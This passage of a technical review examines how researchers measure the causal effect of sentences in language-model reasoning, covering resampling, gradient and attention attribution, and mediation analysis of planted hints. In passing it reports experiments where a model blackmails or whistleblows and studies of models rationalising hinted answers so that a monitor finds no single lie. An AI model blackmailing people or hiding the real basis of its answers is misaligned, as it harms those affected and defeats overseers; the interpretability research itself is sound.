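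Off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, between 24.5% and 27.6% of off-policy sentences also had no visible effect on what the model wrote next, compared with 11.4% of resampled sentences.

That second result is less dramatic than it sounds. Resampled sentences shifted the model's plan 67% of the time, and off-policy ones 62% to 65%. Most of the difference is in how often the model acknowledged the sentence and then carried on, which rose from about 10% to 21%. The contrast in blackmail rates is stronger evidence, although it compares the most extreme result for resampled sentences, a 100% reduction, with a typical near-zero result for the others.

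On maths problems, the order was reversed. Resampled sentences had no visible effect 32.3% of the time, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context. Off-policy text therefore doesn't always have a weak effect, and the results from decision-making scenarios don't necessarily undermine tests that insert errors into arithmetic.

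After the same prefix, the same sentence has the same effect whoever wrote it, so any difference in effect between handwritten and resampled sentences must come from what they say and how they fit the text before them. Choosing candidates by meaning only ensures that they share a general theme. For example, one handwritten doubt was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while one resampled doubt was "However, that's speculative", right after a far-fetched idea about using Kyle's passcode. The resampled sentence responds to a particular claim, and other resampled sentences may add new facts or an alternative plan along with the doubt.

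How natural a sentence sounds doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Macar and colleagues also gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it write insertions, but these were still less effective than resampled sentences. They take this to mean that matching the model's distribution matters more than raw probability. The result is equally consistent with resampled sentences being more specific. An experimenter could test this by writing sentences by hand that address the same claim as the resampled ones.

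Resampling may also succeed at different points in the reasoning. An experimenter can sample a doubt only where the model sometimes produces one, which is the positivity requirement again, and a model that is close to expressing doubt about its plan may change that plan more easily. A fair comparison therefore has to insert both kinds of sentence at the same points.

Off-policy edits can still show whether a model relies on its text at all. If "c = 16 cm" in the triangle trace leads the model to answer 33 cm, the model used that line, even if it was unlikely to make the mistake itself. A null result is much harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the line, corrected it, or gotten the answer from another source. People who plan to edit a model's reasoning need to know the off-policy effect. For example, a doctor who corrects a model's checklist writes what the model failed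 to write, so sampling more text from the model won't show how it responds to her correction.

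## What attention and gradients measure

A researcher who has a model's weights can estimate a sentence's influence without editing the text. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the researcher can compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the answer's probability changes as those numbers change. The researcher can also read the attention weights, which determine how much information the model takes from each earlier token as it processes a later one. Both approaches take little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything new. For the same reason, most versions of them don't measure how changing the sentence would have changed the text the model wrote after it.

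### The slope of the answer's probability

Let F be the log probability of the answer given the prompt and a fixed trace, and let e(i) be the embedding of token i. The gradient ∂F/∂e(i) is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding. Gradient-times-input multiplies each number by its slope and adds up the products:

score(i) = e(i) · ∂F/∂e(i)

One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give a score for every token in the trace, and a sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

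A slope describes only very small changes. In the invented maths example, suppose the expression L can vary smoothly from messy (0) to clean (1). For a trace with a clean expression and no check, the chance of a correct answer is 0.7 and the slope of the log probability is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. But replacing the clean expression with a messy one lowers the chance to 0.2, which lowers the log probability by 1.25.

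Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the slope along a straight line. The researcher picks a baseline b, such as an embedding of zeros, and moves from b to the real embedding as α goes from 0 to 1:

score(i) = (e(i) − b(i)) · ∫ ∂F/∂e(i) dα, with the gradient taken at b + α(e − b)

For the expression, this is the integral of 0.5/(0.2 + 0.5α), which is 1.25, the full change. The scores of all tokens add up to F at the real embeddings minus F at the baseline. But the points along the line are blends that don't match any actual token, so the model may behave oddly there.

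Both methods give the plan a score of zero, although its total effect is 0.152. The chance of a correct answer is 0.2 + 0.5L + 0.2C, which doesn't include the plan, so its slope with respect to the plan is zero everywhere.

In a real model the slope would rarely be exactly zero, because the plan also affects the internal values the model computes at later tokens. The gradient includes that effect but leaves out the plan's effect on which tokens are drawn. If a slightly better plan raised the probability of a clean expression from 0.8 to 0.8001, the same random draw would give a different expression in only one run in 10,000. As the plan changes gradually, the drawn token stays the same and then jumps, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. Attribution software therefore treats the written tokens as fixed and measures a direct effect, as does deleting a sentence and keeping the later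 text.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines "thought attribution" as a task in which the query and the model's thoughts are both input, and only the final response is output. In *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026), Wang, Liu and Ren used integrated gradients to choose which parts of long traces to train on. They favoured segments whose tokens had large scores, some positive and some negative, which they interpret as evidence of reflection. This training made models more accurate and less verbose. The scores are evidently useful for selecting text, but a segment that matters only because of what it led the model to write next would score low.

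### Scoring the whole response

One way to credit a plan is to explain the probability of the entire response, including the reasoning. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for words in the prompt. It replaces the words under study with end-of-text markers, runs the model on the original and altered prompts with the same stored response, and divides the change in the response's log probability among the replaced words.

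Liang and colleagues divide it exactly by replacing the gradient's slopes with secant slopes. A secant slope is the change in an output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. In the example above, the ordinary slope is 0.71 and the secant slope is 1.25. When the model multiplies two quantities that both change, the method splits the joint part equally between them, which is equivalent to averaging over the two orders of change, as a Shapley value does. A positive score means that a word supported the response, and a negative score means that the word worked against it. On 10 of 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B, removing the words this method scored highest lowered the stored response's probability faster than removing those scored highest by six other methods.

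The same calculation for the plan in the invented example, in a trace with a clean expression, no check and a correct answer, compares:

- With a plan: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448
- Without one: 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224

The log probability differs by 0.69, so the plan now gets credit for making the clean expression more likely. The total effect is smaller. The plan raises the overall success rate from 0.512 to 0.664, a difference of only 0.26 in log probability, because a model without a plan can still reach the right answer by other routes, such as a messy expression followed by a check. Explaining one stored response covers only the route that response took. In a trace with a messy expression, no check and a wrong answer, the same plan would score −1.10.

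### A derivative that accounts for sampling

Averaging over many sampled traces, and counting each by whether it succeeds, covers all the routes. The score-function estimator does this with derivatives. It is also known as REINFORCE, and reinforcement learning uses it to train models from rewards. Let τ be everything the model writes from some point on, R(τ) its reward (1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise), and h the quantity to vary:

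∂E[R] / ∂h = E[ R(τ) × ∂ log P(τ | h) / ∂h ]

The derivative applies to the probability of drawing each trace, which changes smoothly, so it doesn't matter that the drawn tokens jump.

In the invented example, let a be the amount of plan, from 0 to 1, so that the chance of a clean expression is 0.4 + 0.4a. With a full plan, the slope of the log probability is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a clean expression and −0.4/0.2 = −2 for a messy one. If the model checks as usual, it succeeds 74% of the time after a clean expression and 36% after a messy one. The estimate is therefore:

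0.8 × 0.74 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.36 × 2 = 0.296 − 0.144 = 0.152

This equals the plan's total effect, even though every trace in the calculation has a plan, because the example's success rate rises linearly as a goes from 0 to 1. Half a plan (a = 0.5) has no meaning as text, and in a real model the slope at the actual plan could be very different from the effect of replacing that plan.

What the estimator measures depends on h, the variable it differentiates with respect to. In training, h is the model's weights, so the derivative shows how to adjust the model and doesn't measure the effect of any reasoning step. *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead differentiates with respect to activations, the values the model computes internally as it writes. Like integrated gradients, it averages the derivatives taken between zero and each activation's actual value.

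To test the scores, the researchers set random groups of neurons to zero while a small Qwen maths model wrote its solutions, and noted which groups reduced accuracy most. About 31% of the neurons found this way were also among the new method's top-scoring neurons, compared with 9% for integrated gradients and 6% for a random choice. With a DeepSeek model whose solutions averaged about 4,000 tokens, the figures were 25%, 7% and 6%. On long traces, integrated gradients was therefore hardly better than chance at finding the neurons that most affect accuracy when the model writes its own text. Sampling may not explain the whole gap between the two methods, because the new method also uses a reward for good solutions, while integrated gradients explains the model's predictions whether or not they are right.

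Setting the highest-scoring features to zero cut accuracy on competition maths from 63% to 29%, while setting random features to zero cut it to 60%. The gains from amplifying high-scoring neurons are less convincing. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, amplifying them raised the Qwen model's score from three correct answers to six, but amplifying random neurons raised it to five.

In Li and colleagues' formula, each activation affects only the next token, but in the model it can also affect later tokens through attention. Their scores are for neurons across whole solutions, so they can't be used to rank the sentences in a trace. A researcher could apply the same estimator to a sentence's embeddings, but each estimate would be noisy and need many sampled continuations, which would lose most of the compute savings over resampling.

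### Chaining attributions through the reasoning

Another group of methods follows influence backwards through one fixed trace, usually to find which parts of the prompt an answer came from. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, show why a single attribution fails at this. They had Qwen3-8B find several facts in a long text, then attributed its answer to all the text before the answer. When the model reasoned first, more than 90% of the credit went to its own reasoning, and the share of relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to 9%.

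Their method, FlashTrace, passes that credit on:

1. Attribute the answer to all earlier tokens.
2. Treat the reasoning tokens as a new target, weighted by the credit they received, and attribute them to the text before them.
3. Multiply the second set of prompt scores by the fraction of credit that went to the reasoning, and add it to the first set.

The attribution at each stage measures how much a token's internal vector would shrink without a given contribution. On a task that requires following a short chain of variable assignments, the method recovered 70% of the relevant tokens, compared with 21% for the best alternative. It also processes a whole span of tokens at once, so explaining 5,000 generated tokens took less than 20 seconds instead of more than 38 minutes.

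Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, add up every path through the trace. If the matrix A holds the direct influence of each token on each later one, A² holds the influence through one intermediate token, A³ through two, and so on. The total is:

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Here *I* is the identity matrix. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a similar sum over paths for models that reason about images. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* builds its graph from attention weights and gives more training credit to tokens that carry more of the flow from question to answer.

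Chaining can recover a total effect if the links measure the right thing. In the invented example, a plan raises the chance of a clean expression by 0.4. A clean expression raises the chance of success by 0.5 directly, and lowers the chance of a check by 0.6. A check adds 0.2. Multiplying along the plan's two paths and adding the results gives:

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−0.6) × 0.2 = 0.20 − 0.048 = 0.152

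This works because each link measures how an earlier step changes the model's choice among alternatives, and because the effects in the example are additive.

The published methods meet neither condition. Walker and Ewetz set negative influences to zero because, they argue, negative values would make the totals unstable. Doing so here would remove the second path and leave 0.20. They also scale the influences on each token to sum to one, so a plan that was the only influence on the expression would get a score of one whether it raised the chance of a clean expression by 40 percentage points or by 4. They present the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence and don't claim that it describes the model's internal computation.

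The more basic obstacle is that the links describe only the tokens the model wrote. In the triangle trace, the last step uses the number in "c = 13 cm", so a chained method would give that line a lot of credit. Resampling gives it almost none, because the model would soon write the line again. Both results can be right, since the chained score shows where the information in this trace came from, and resampling shows what would have happened without the line. The usual tests of chained methods don't check what would have happened. Pan and colleagues remove high-scoring prompt tokens and measure the probability of the stored response, so a method can score very well on this test without predicting what the model would write instead.

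### Receiver heads

A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights. The 14-billion-parameter model in *Thought Anchors* has 48 layers with 40 heads each. For every head, Bogdan and colleagues measured how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some, called receiver heads, concentrated it on a few sentences. Bogdan and colleagues identified receiver heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest.

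Heads that concentrated their attention on particular sentences in one half of the problems tended to do so in the other half too (correlation 0.67). The 16 most concentrated heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads, although randomly chosen heads reached 0.45.

Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and little to calculations. This matches the resampling results except for self-checks, which had little effect on the answer. Disabling the receiver heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads. That is evidence that the receiver heads contribute to accuracy, but it doesn't show which sentences they depend on.

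High attention to a sentence doesn't establish that the sentence had an effect. An attention head multiplies its attention weight on an earlier token by a vector computed from that token, and the vector may be small or irrelevant to the answer. A sentence can also change the reasoning only through the next line and receive no attention from anything after that line. Across traces, receiver-head attention had an average rank correlation of 0.22 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.30) with a sentence's effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling.

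### Suppressing attention

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and ran the model over the rest of the trace without changing the text. They used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed at each later token, and averaged the logarithms of these divergences over each later sentence. Like masking the sentence's text, this estimates its direct effect on each later sentence.

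The results correlated positively with resampling in 19 of 20 traces, with an average rank correlation of 0.20 (0.12 to 0.27). For sentences fewer than five places apart, the average was 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40). Bogdan and colleagues consider these values substantial because the two methods measure partly different effects and the resampled scores contain noise.

The two measures agree in 19 of 20 traces, so they are very unlikely to be unrelated. But a correlation of 0.20 is far too weak for one to replace the other. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a pair of sentences in the upper half on one measure would also be in the upper half on the other about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.34 would raise this to about 62%.

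Both methods could be right despite the low correlation, because a direct effect and a total effect can differ greatly, as they do for the plan. The correlation is higher for neighbouring sentences, which have less text between them for influence to pass through. Noise would lower the correlation further. The resampled score can also be negative, when a sentence makes a later one less likely, while KL divergence can't. But if both measures tend to be larger for sentences that are close together, distance alone could produce some of the agreement. Correlating two halves of the resampling data would show how high a correlation the noise allows.

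Versions of suppression that need less compute seem to perform much worse. Wei and colleagues removed a sentence's attention in a single layer and passed the result through a small network to estimate the new predictions. On school maths problems, the best version scored 107 for the Llama-based model, less than half the score of AttriCoT's deletions.

### Interventions on internal features

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*) looked for internal features that a model uses both when it answers immediately and when it reasons first. They extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They used only questions on which the model gave the same answer both ways. They then removed the shared features from the immediate-answer run and measured how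 much the answer's probability fell.

The two runs shared many features in the five models tested, but the amount of overlap barely predicted the effect of removing the shared features. When overlap was above its median, the effect was above its own median 54% of the time. Removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect, so the shared features do support the answer.

Wang and colleagues treat a large drop as evidence of faithful reasoning. This interpretation is generous because they compare the runs at the point where the model gives its answer, and the answer is the same in both. Some shared features may therefore represent only that answer, and removing them would lower the answer's probability however the model had reached it. The test also never changes the reasoning text, so it can't measure how much a step contributed to the answer.

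### When the test changes the mechanism

In *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026), Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University argue that interventions on reasoning can alter the mechanism they are meant to reveal. They had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers in writing, then changed one digit in a step. For example, after "111 + 400 = 511", they changed "511 + 30" to "611 + 30" and checked whether the model wrote 641 or the original 541. Across the steps they tested, the model's output followed the altered number 39% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original answer about half the time.

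The model may often ignore its written steps, or it may detect the error and shift its attention away from it. Kang and colleagues tested the second explanation. For one of the addition steps, they recorded attention patterns on 20 other problems with no errors and forced the model to use those patterns on the altered text. The share of outputs that followed the altered number rose from 21% to 73%. When they instead used patterns from problems that did contain an altered digit, the share was 15%, so forcing a pattern doesn't by itself produce the increase.

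This is good evidence that a model can rely on a number in ordinary text and stop relying on it when the number is wrong. It is less certain how much the model relies on the number in an ordinary run, because normal attention and altered text never occur together unless forced. The model can also do three-digit addition without the written steps, an option it may lack on harder problems.

The measured effect of the edit is correct as a comparison between 511 and 611. A model that reads 611 in that position tends to write 541, and its correction of the error is part of the total effect. But this doesn't show that the original 511 played no part in producing 541. A gradient avoids that mistaken inference because it describes a tiny change to a trace that contains no error for the model to detect. However, the model reads either 511 or 611, never a blend of the two, so the gradient at 511 may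 poorly predict what the model would do with any other number.

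## Separating the prompt's direct influence from its influence through the reasoning

An experimenter can also change the prompt, rather than the reasoning, and trace how the change affects the answer. The change is usually an added hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, the 2023 paper this kind of test comes from, found that such hints can heavily influence a model's reasoning, which may then misrepresent why the model gave its answer. A hint that the reasoning doesn't mention might affect the answer directly, or it might change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference, separates these two effects.

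### Dividing up the effect of a hint

Suppose a model picks B 20% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with one, a total effect of 30 percentage points. An experimenter moves the reasoning that the model wrote with the hint into a prompt without the hint and asks for the answer. The model now picks B 40% of the time.

Only the reasoning can explain the rise from 20% to 40%, because the hint is no longer there when the model answers. These 20 points are the natural indirect effect. The other 10 points require the hint itself to be in the prompt at the moment of answering, and they are the natural direct effect. If R(1) is the reasoning written with the hint, R(0) is the reasoning written without it, and Y is 1 when the model answers B, then:

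- Indirect effect = E[Y(no hint, R(1))] − E[Y(no hint, R(0))] = 0.40 − 0.20
- Direct effect = E[Y(hint, R(1))] − E[Y(no hint, R(1))] = 0.50 − 0.40

"Natural" means that the reasoning is whatever the model would write under one of the two prompts. A controlled direct effect is measured with the reasoning held at one fixed text, as in the deletion tests.

There is a fourth combination, in which the model reads the hint but is given reasoning written without it. Suppose it then picks B 25% of the time:

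| Prompt when answering | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 20% | 40% |
| Hint | 25% | 50% |

A second way to divide the total gives a direct effect of 5 points (20% to 25%) and an indirect effect of 25 points (25% to 50%). Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, uses this division. Both divisions add up to 30 points, but they differ because the reasoning has a larger effect when the hint is present. A researcher who measures both effects from the 20% baseline gets 5 and 20, which leaves 5 points unexplained.

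### Why sampling is enough for the whole text

In medicine, these effects are hard to estimate. Miles gives the example of two HIV drug regimens that may differ in how consistently patients take their pills. The natural indirect effect depends on what would happen to patients on one regimen if they took their pills as they would have on the other. Nobody can observe a patient under both regimens, so researchers must assume that certain outcomes in one hypothetical world are independent of behaviour in another. Miles points out that no data could refute this "cross-world" assumption.

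With a language model, the experimenter can copy reasoning written under the hint and place it after a prompt without the hint. No other variable comes between the prompt and the reasoning, so the hint can't have changed one that affects both the reasoning and the answer. The random draws used to sample the reasoning are also independent of the one used to sample the answer. Averaging over many transplanted traces therefore gives the natural direct and indirect effects.

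*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) describes a related idea from Robins and Richardson, who imagine splitting a treatment into a part that affects the mediator and a part that affects the outcome. This is a thought experiment for most drugs, but with a language model the experimenter can do it by showing the hint while the model reasons and withholding it while the model answers.

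The result still depends on where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. If the last line of the reasoning is "so the answer is B", the model will probably copy it, and almost all of the hint's effect will count as indirect, even if the hint influenced nothing before that line.

### Why it fails for one step in the middle

The same approach doesn't work for a single later step, because the hint may already have changed the text before it. Suppose a model answers B if and only if it writes both an early remark in favour of B and a later sentence ruling out C. The remark appears in 20% of runs without the hint and 60% with it. Under either prompt, the model rules out C 90% of the time after the remark and 40% of the time otherwise. It therefore answers B in 18% of runs without the hint and 54% with it, so the hint's total effect is 36 percentage points.

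To find how much of this passes through the later sentence, we need to know how often the model would answer B if the hint had its usual effect on the early remark, but the model ruled out C only in the runs where it would have done so without the hint. That depends on which runs contain the remark under each prompt:

- If the 20% of runs that have the remark without the hint also have it with the hint, the model answers B in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 34% of runs, and the indirect effect is 54 − 34 = 20 points.
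- If none of them do, the model answers B in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of runs, and the indirect effect is 30 points.

The second case is less plausible, since the hint would have to remove the remark from some runs. But separate samples from the two prompts show 20% and 60% in both cases, so more sampling can't determine which one is true.

Miles calls a variable like the early remark a recanting witness. It has to take its hinted value when it influences the answer and its unhinted value when it influences the later sentence. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) notes that the problem remains even if researchers can observe and control for the earlier variable. This is treatment-confounder feedback again, with the hint as the treatment.

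Interventional effects are the usual substitute. They replace the later sentence with a random draw, G, from the sentences the model writes at that point across all runs with the hint, G(1), or without it, G(0):

- Interventional indirect effect = E[Y(hint, G(1))] − E[Y(hint, G(0))]
- Interventional direct effect = E[Y(hint, G(0))] − E[Y(no hint, G(0))]

In the example, the model rules out C in 70% of runs with the hint and 50% without it. The indirect effect is 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 12 points, and the direct effect is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 20 points. They add up to 32 points instead of 36 because a random draw doesn't depend on whether the early remark is present, while the model usually rules out C after making that remark. According to *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026), natural and interventional effects are equal when the earlier variable and the mediator don't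 interact. Here they interact because the model needs both sentences.

Miles also shows that an interventional indirect effect can be positive even when there is no mediation in any individual case. Suppose half of all runs use algebra and half use trial and error. In the algebra runs, the hint raises the chance of a particular sentence from 20% to 80%, but the answer doesn't depend on that sentence. In the other runs, the sentence appears half the time with or without the hint, and it determines the answer. Across all runs, the hint raises the sentence's frequency from 35% to 65%, or 30 percentage points. Because the sentence determines the answer in half the runs, the interventional indirect effect is 15 points, even though the hint doesn't change the answer through that sentence in any run.

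Single sentences of reasoning are also hard to test in practice, because a sentence from one run may make little sense in another. Macar and colleagues found that sentences moved between contexts often had little effect. It is usually better to measure the effect of all the reasoning up to a given sentence. That block starts right after the prompt, so we can estimate its effect by moving it, as we can with the whole text.

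### Moving the reasoning one sentence at a time

Macar and colleagues ran this experiment on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, with the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from *Thought Anchors*. The hint was that a professor favoured one wrong option. They sampled 100 answers to each question with and without the hint, and found 40 questions on which the hint made that option at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each of these questions, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the trace after every sentence, appended the text before the cut to the prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each cut.

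The more text they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, and the model without the hint didn't immediately reject the biased text. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. They argue that the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to backtrack. Across all their traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model saw the hint.

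This is sound evidence that text can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, and it doesn't depend on the assumptions behind the regression on résumé decisions. But the curves rise partly because of how the traces were chosen. If a trace ends in B, the chance of B must rise from its starting value to near certainty by the end, whether or not there was a hint. Choosing traces that ended in B also inflates the indirect effect. In the first example, the 40% might be an average of 75% for transplanted traces that had ended in B and 5% for the others. Using only the first group would give an indirect effect of 55 points, more than the hint's total effect of 30.

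A fair comparison would apply the same procedure to traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) acknowledge in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* that their version lacks this control. They used the same model on medical questions, with 20 traces for each of two kinds of misleading cue. The chance of the wrong answer typically reached one half about 35% of the way through the trace when the cue was a fabricated clinical claim, and 72% of the way through when the cue merely asserted that an option was correct.

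Comparing the cues is more informative than looking at either curve alone, because the traces were selected the same way for both. A false claim plausibly gives the model something to reason from that a bare assertion doesn't. The late rise under bare assertions could also be ordinary commitment to an answer near the end, as Linzmayer and Elhadad point out. These traces were also unusual in not mentioning the cue, since between 81% and 98% of traces mentioned it across their two open models and both cues.

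### How the split varies with the hint

Zaman and Srivastava estimated direct and indirect effects for three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, a metadata tag that named an answer, and black squares that marked the correct option in several worked examples and the suggested option in the question itself. They analysed reasoning that didn't mention the hint and measured how the probability of the hinted answer changed.

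With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models and on all three question sets. It was often similar in size to the direct effect, though Gemma's direct effect was larger on two sets and Llama-3-8B's indirect effect was larger on two. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for the metadata tag, but generally smaller for the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the tag reveals the answer directly, so the reasoning adds little, while a subtler hint affects the answer through the reasoning.

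Another of their tests supports this. They took cases where the model had switched to the hinted answer, kept the hint in the prompt, and replaced the reasoning with "...". When the hint was the metadata tag, replacing the reasoning changed Llama-3.3-70B's answer in only one of 471 cases on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions. When the hint was the black squares, it changed Qwen-3-32B's answer in 47 of 65 cases.

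The Llama model's reasoning under the metadata tag also had a nonzero indirect effect, even though the model hardly ever needed that reasoning to reach the hinted answer. The two results are compatible if the tag and the reasoning each make the hinted answer more likely, as with the two interchangeable sentences described earlier.

For Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata tag was negative on both sets of questions tested. Reasoning written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely than reasoning written without it, once the tag was gone. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the reasoning may suppress the hinted answer. The effect is probably small, however. They always hinted at an option the model hadn't chosen by itself, so that option's probability was probably close to zero to begin with and had little room to fall. (Effects with opposite signs also make a "mediated share"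 hard to interpret, since it can exceed 100%, as *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) notes.)

This study measures both effects against the unhinted baseline, so they need not add up to the total effect. It measures them only for reasoning that doesn't mention the hint, and Qwen-3-32B had no such reasoning to analyse on OpenbookQA with the professor hint.

### Four causal structures

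Other researchers use similar tests to sort models into types. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, asked two questions about each combination of model and task. Does corrupting the reasoning change accuracy when the instruction stays the same? And does changing the instruction, for example by adding "I think the answer is" and a wrong answer, change accuracy when the reasoning stays the same? The two results define four structures. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, repeated the analysis with reasoning models:

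| Structure | Reasoning matters | Instruction matters | 2024, of 24 | 2025, ordinary models, of 30 | 2025, reasoning models, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| Common cause | No | Yes | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Isolation | No | No | 5 | 8 | 1 |

Bao and colleagues regard the causal chain as ideal because the answer then depends on the reasoning alone. In a common-cause structure, the reasoning explains an answer that the model reached some other way. GPT-3.5 showed this second structure on addition problems. Putting random digits in its working lowered accuracy only from 78% to 76%, but a wrong suggestion in the instruction lowered it to 23%, even when the original working was kept.

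Fu and colleagues found a causal chain on five of six tasks for both DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which were trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They found one on only three of the six tasks for three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output, and for an ordinary Qwen model built on the same base as one of those three. This suggests that reinforcement learning matters more than long reasoning itself, but the evidence is limited to two models trained by reinforcement learning and a difference of two tasks.

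The categories are also fragile. Every arrow exists in an autoregressive model, but these studies count one as missing when its effect isn't statistically significant. Corrupting GPT-4's reasoning on the logic test FOLIO lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, which counted as no effect because it wasn't significant with 204 questions, while a smaller drop of 4.0 points for GPT-3.5 on LogiQA, with 600 questions, counted as an effect. Both papers classify the same 24 combinations of older models and tasks, but seven change category from one paper to the other. For example, GPT-4 on school maths problems goes from a causal chain to isolation.

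In reasoning models, Fu and colleagues tested the long private thinking separately from the worked solution that follows it. Randomising DeepSeek-R1's thinking lowered its accuracy on multiplication only from 99.0% to 98.8%, while randomising the solution lowered it to 65.2%. They kept the solution fixed in the first test, so the 0.2-point drop reflects only the thinking's direct effect on the answer.

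A causal chain from prompt to reasoning to answer does not rule out bias either. The test holds the reasoning fixed, so it would not detect a hint that changed the answer entirely by distorting the reasoning.

### Rationalisation or biased reasoning

Researchers disagree about how a hint affects a model's answer when the reasoning doesn't mention it. One view is that the model settles on the hinted answer and then writes a justification for it. *Inference-Time-Compute*, a research note by Chua and Evans, calls this "post-hoc motivated reasoning". Macar and colleagues instead regard the text as "a genuine, albeit biased, reasoning process". They argue that if the hint nudges the reasoning at many points, a monitor may find no single lie to detect.

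A positive indirect effect is consistent with both views. Even a justification written for a fixed conclusion can make the hinted answer more likely when it is moved to a clean prompt. Fewer uses of "Wait" are also consistent with both, since a model that had already settled on an answer would be less likely to reconsider. Macar and colleagues also cite the finding that hints usually fail to change the answer, but this is weak evidence about the cases where hints do change it.

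A large direct effect is better evidence of rationalisation, because the model then gives the hinted answer regardless of its reasoning. This is sometimes visible in the text. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) classified 500 traces in which a model gave in to a misleading nudge. In 35% of the traces on factual questions and 16% of those on moral questions, the model reasoned to the correct conclusion and then gave the wrong answer. Most of the other traces contained flawed reasoning, which either view could explain.

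Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for a decision made before the reasoning begins. They trained probes (small classifiers applied to a model's internal activations) to predict whether a hint would change the answer. Probes applied before the model had written anything predicted this about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole trace. Other probes could identify the hinted option at the start of the reasoning and again near the end, but were close to chance in the middle.

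Those results fit rationalisation, but being able to predict an answer doesn't mean the model has already chosen it. The probe may detect that the model is unsure about the question, and a prompt can more easily sway an unsure model, either directly or through the reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin also had the model always pick its most probable token, so each prompt led to only one answer.

Sampling repeatedly from one prompt gives more direct evidence. Before the first token of reasoning, the model's internal state is the same in every run. If a hinted prompt leads to B in only half of the runs, the prompt alone can't have settled the answer. The difference must come from the reasoning text or from the random sampling of the answer itself. If nearly every run ends in B, the prompt may well have settled the answer before the reasoning began.

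*Legibility is Not Interpretability* found signs that answers were settled early on a set of 100 questions. When the prompt had no cue, 58% of responses contained at least one step that noticeably changed the chance of the final answer, compared with only 15% when it had one. The pattern was about the same on the 58 questions where the cue had changed the model's answer. These results don't rule out a gradual bias, because many small changes could each fall below the study's threshold of 0.1.

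Models can also rationalise without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions, with a coherent-looking argument each time.

Both processes probably occur, and which one dominates seems to depend on the kind of hint. A tag that gives away the answer mostly influences it directly, while subtler cues mostly act through the reasoning. To find out when a particular answer was fixed, an experimenter could add a second arm to the transplant experiment, continuing from each cut with the hint still in the prompt. If the answer was fixed at the outset, the bias in this arm would be close to its final level from the first sentence. If the bias built up gradually, it would rise in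 both arms together.

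## What would have happened in this particular run

When a researcher changes a step and samples 100 continuations, each continuation uses new random draws. The results show what the model tends to do from that point, but not what one finished run would have done if that step had been different. If an AI agent refuses someone a loan, that person may care only about the run that decided their case. To find out what would have happened in that run, an experimenter has to change the step and keep the later random draws the same.

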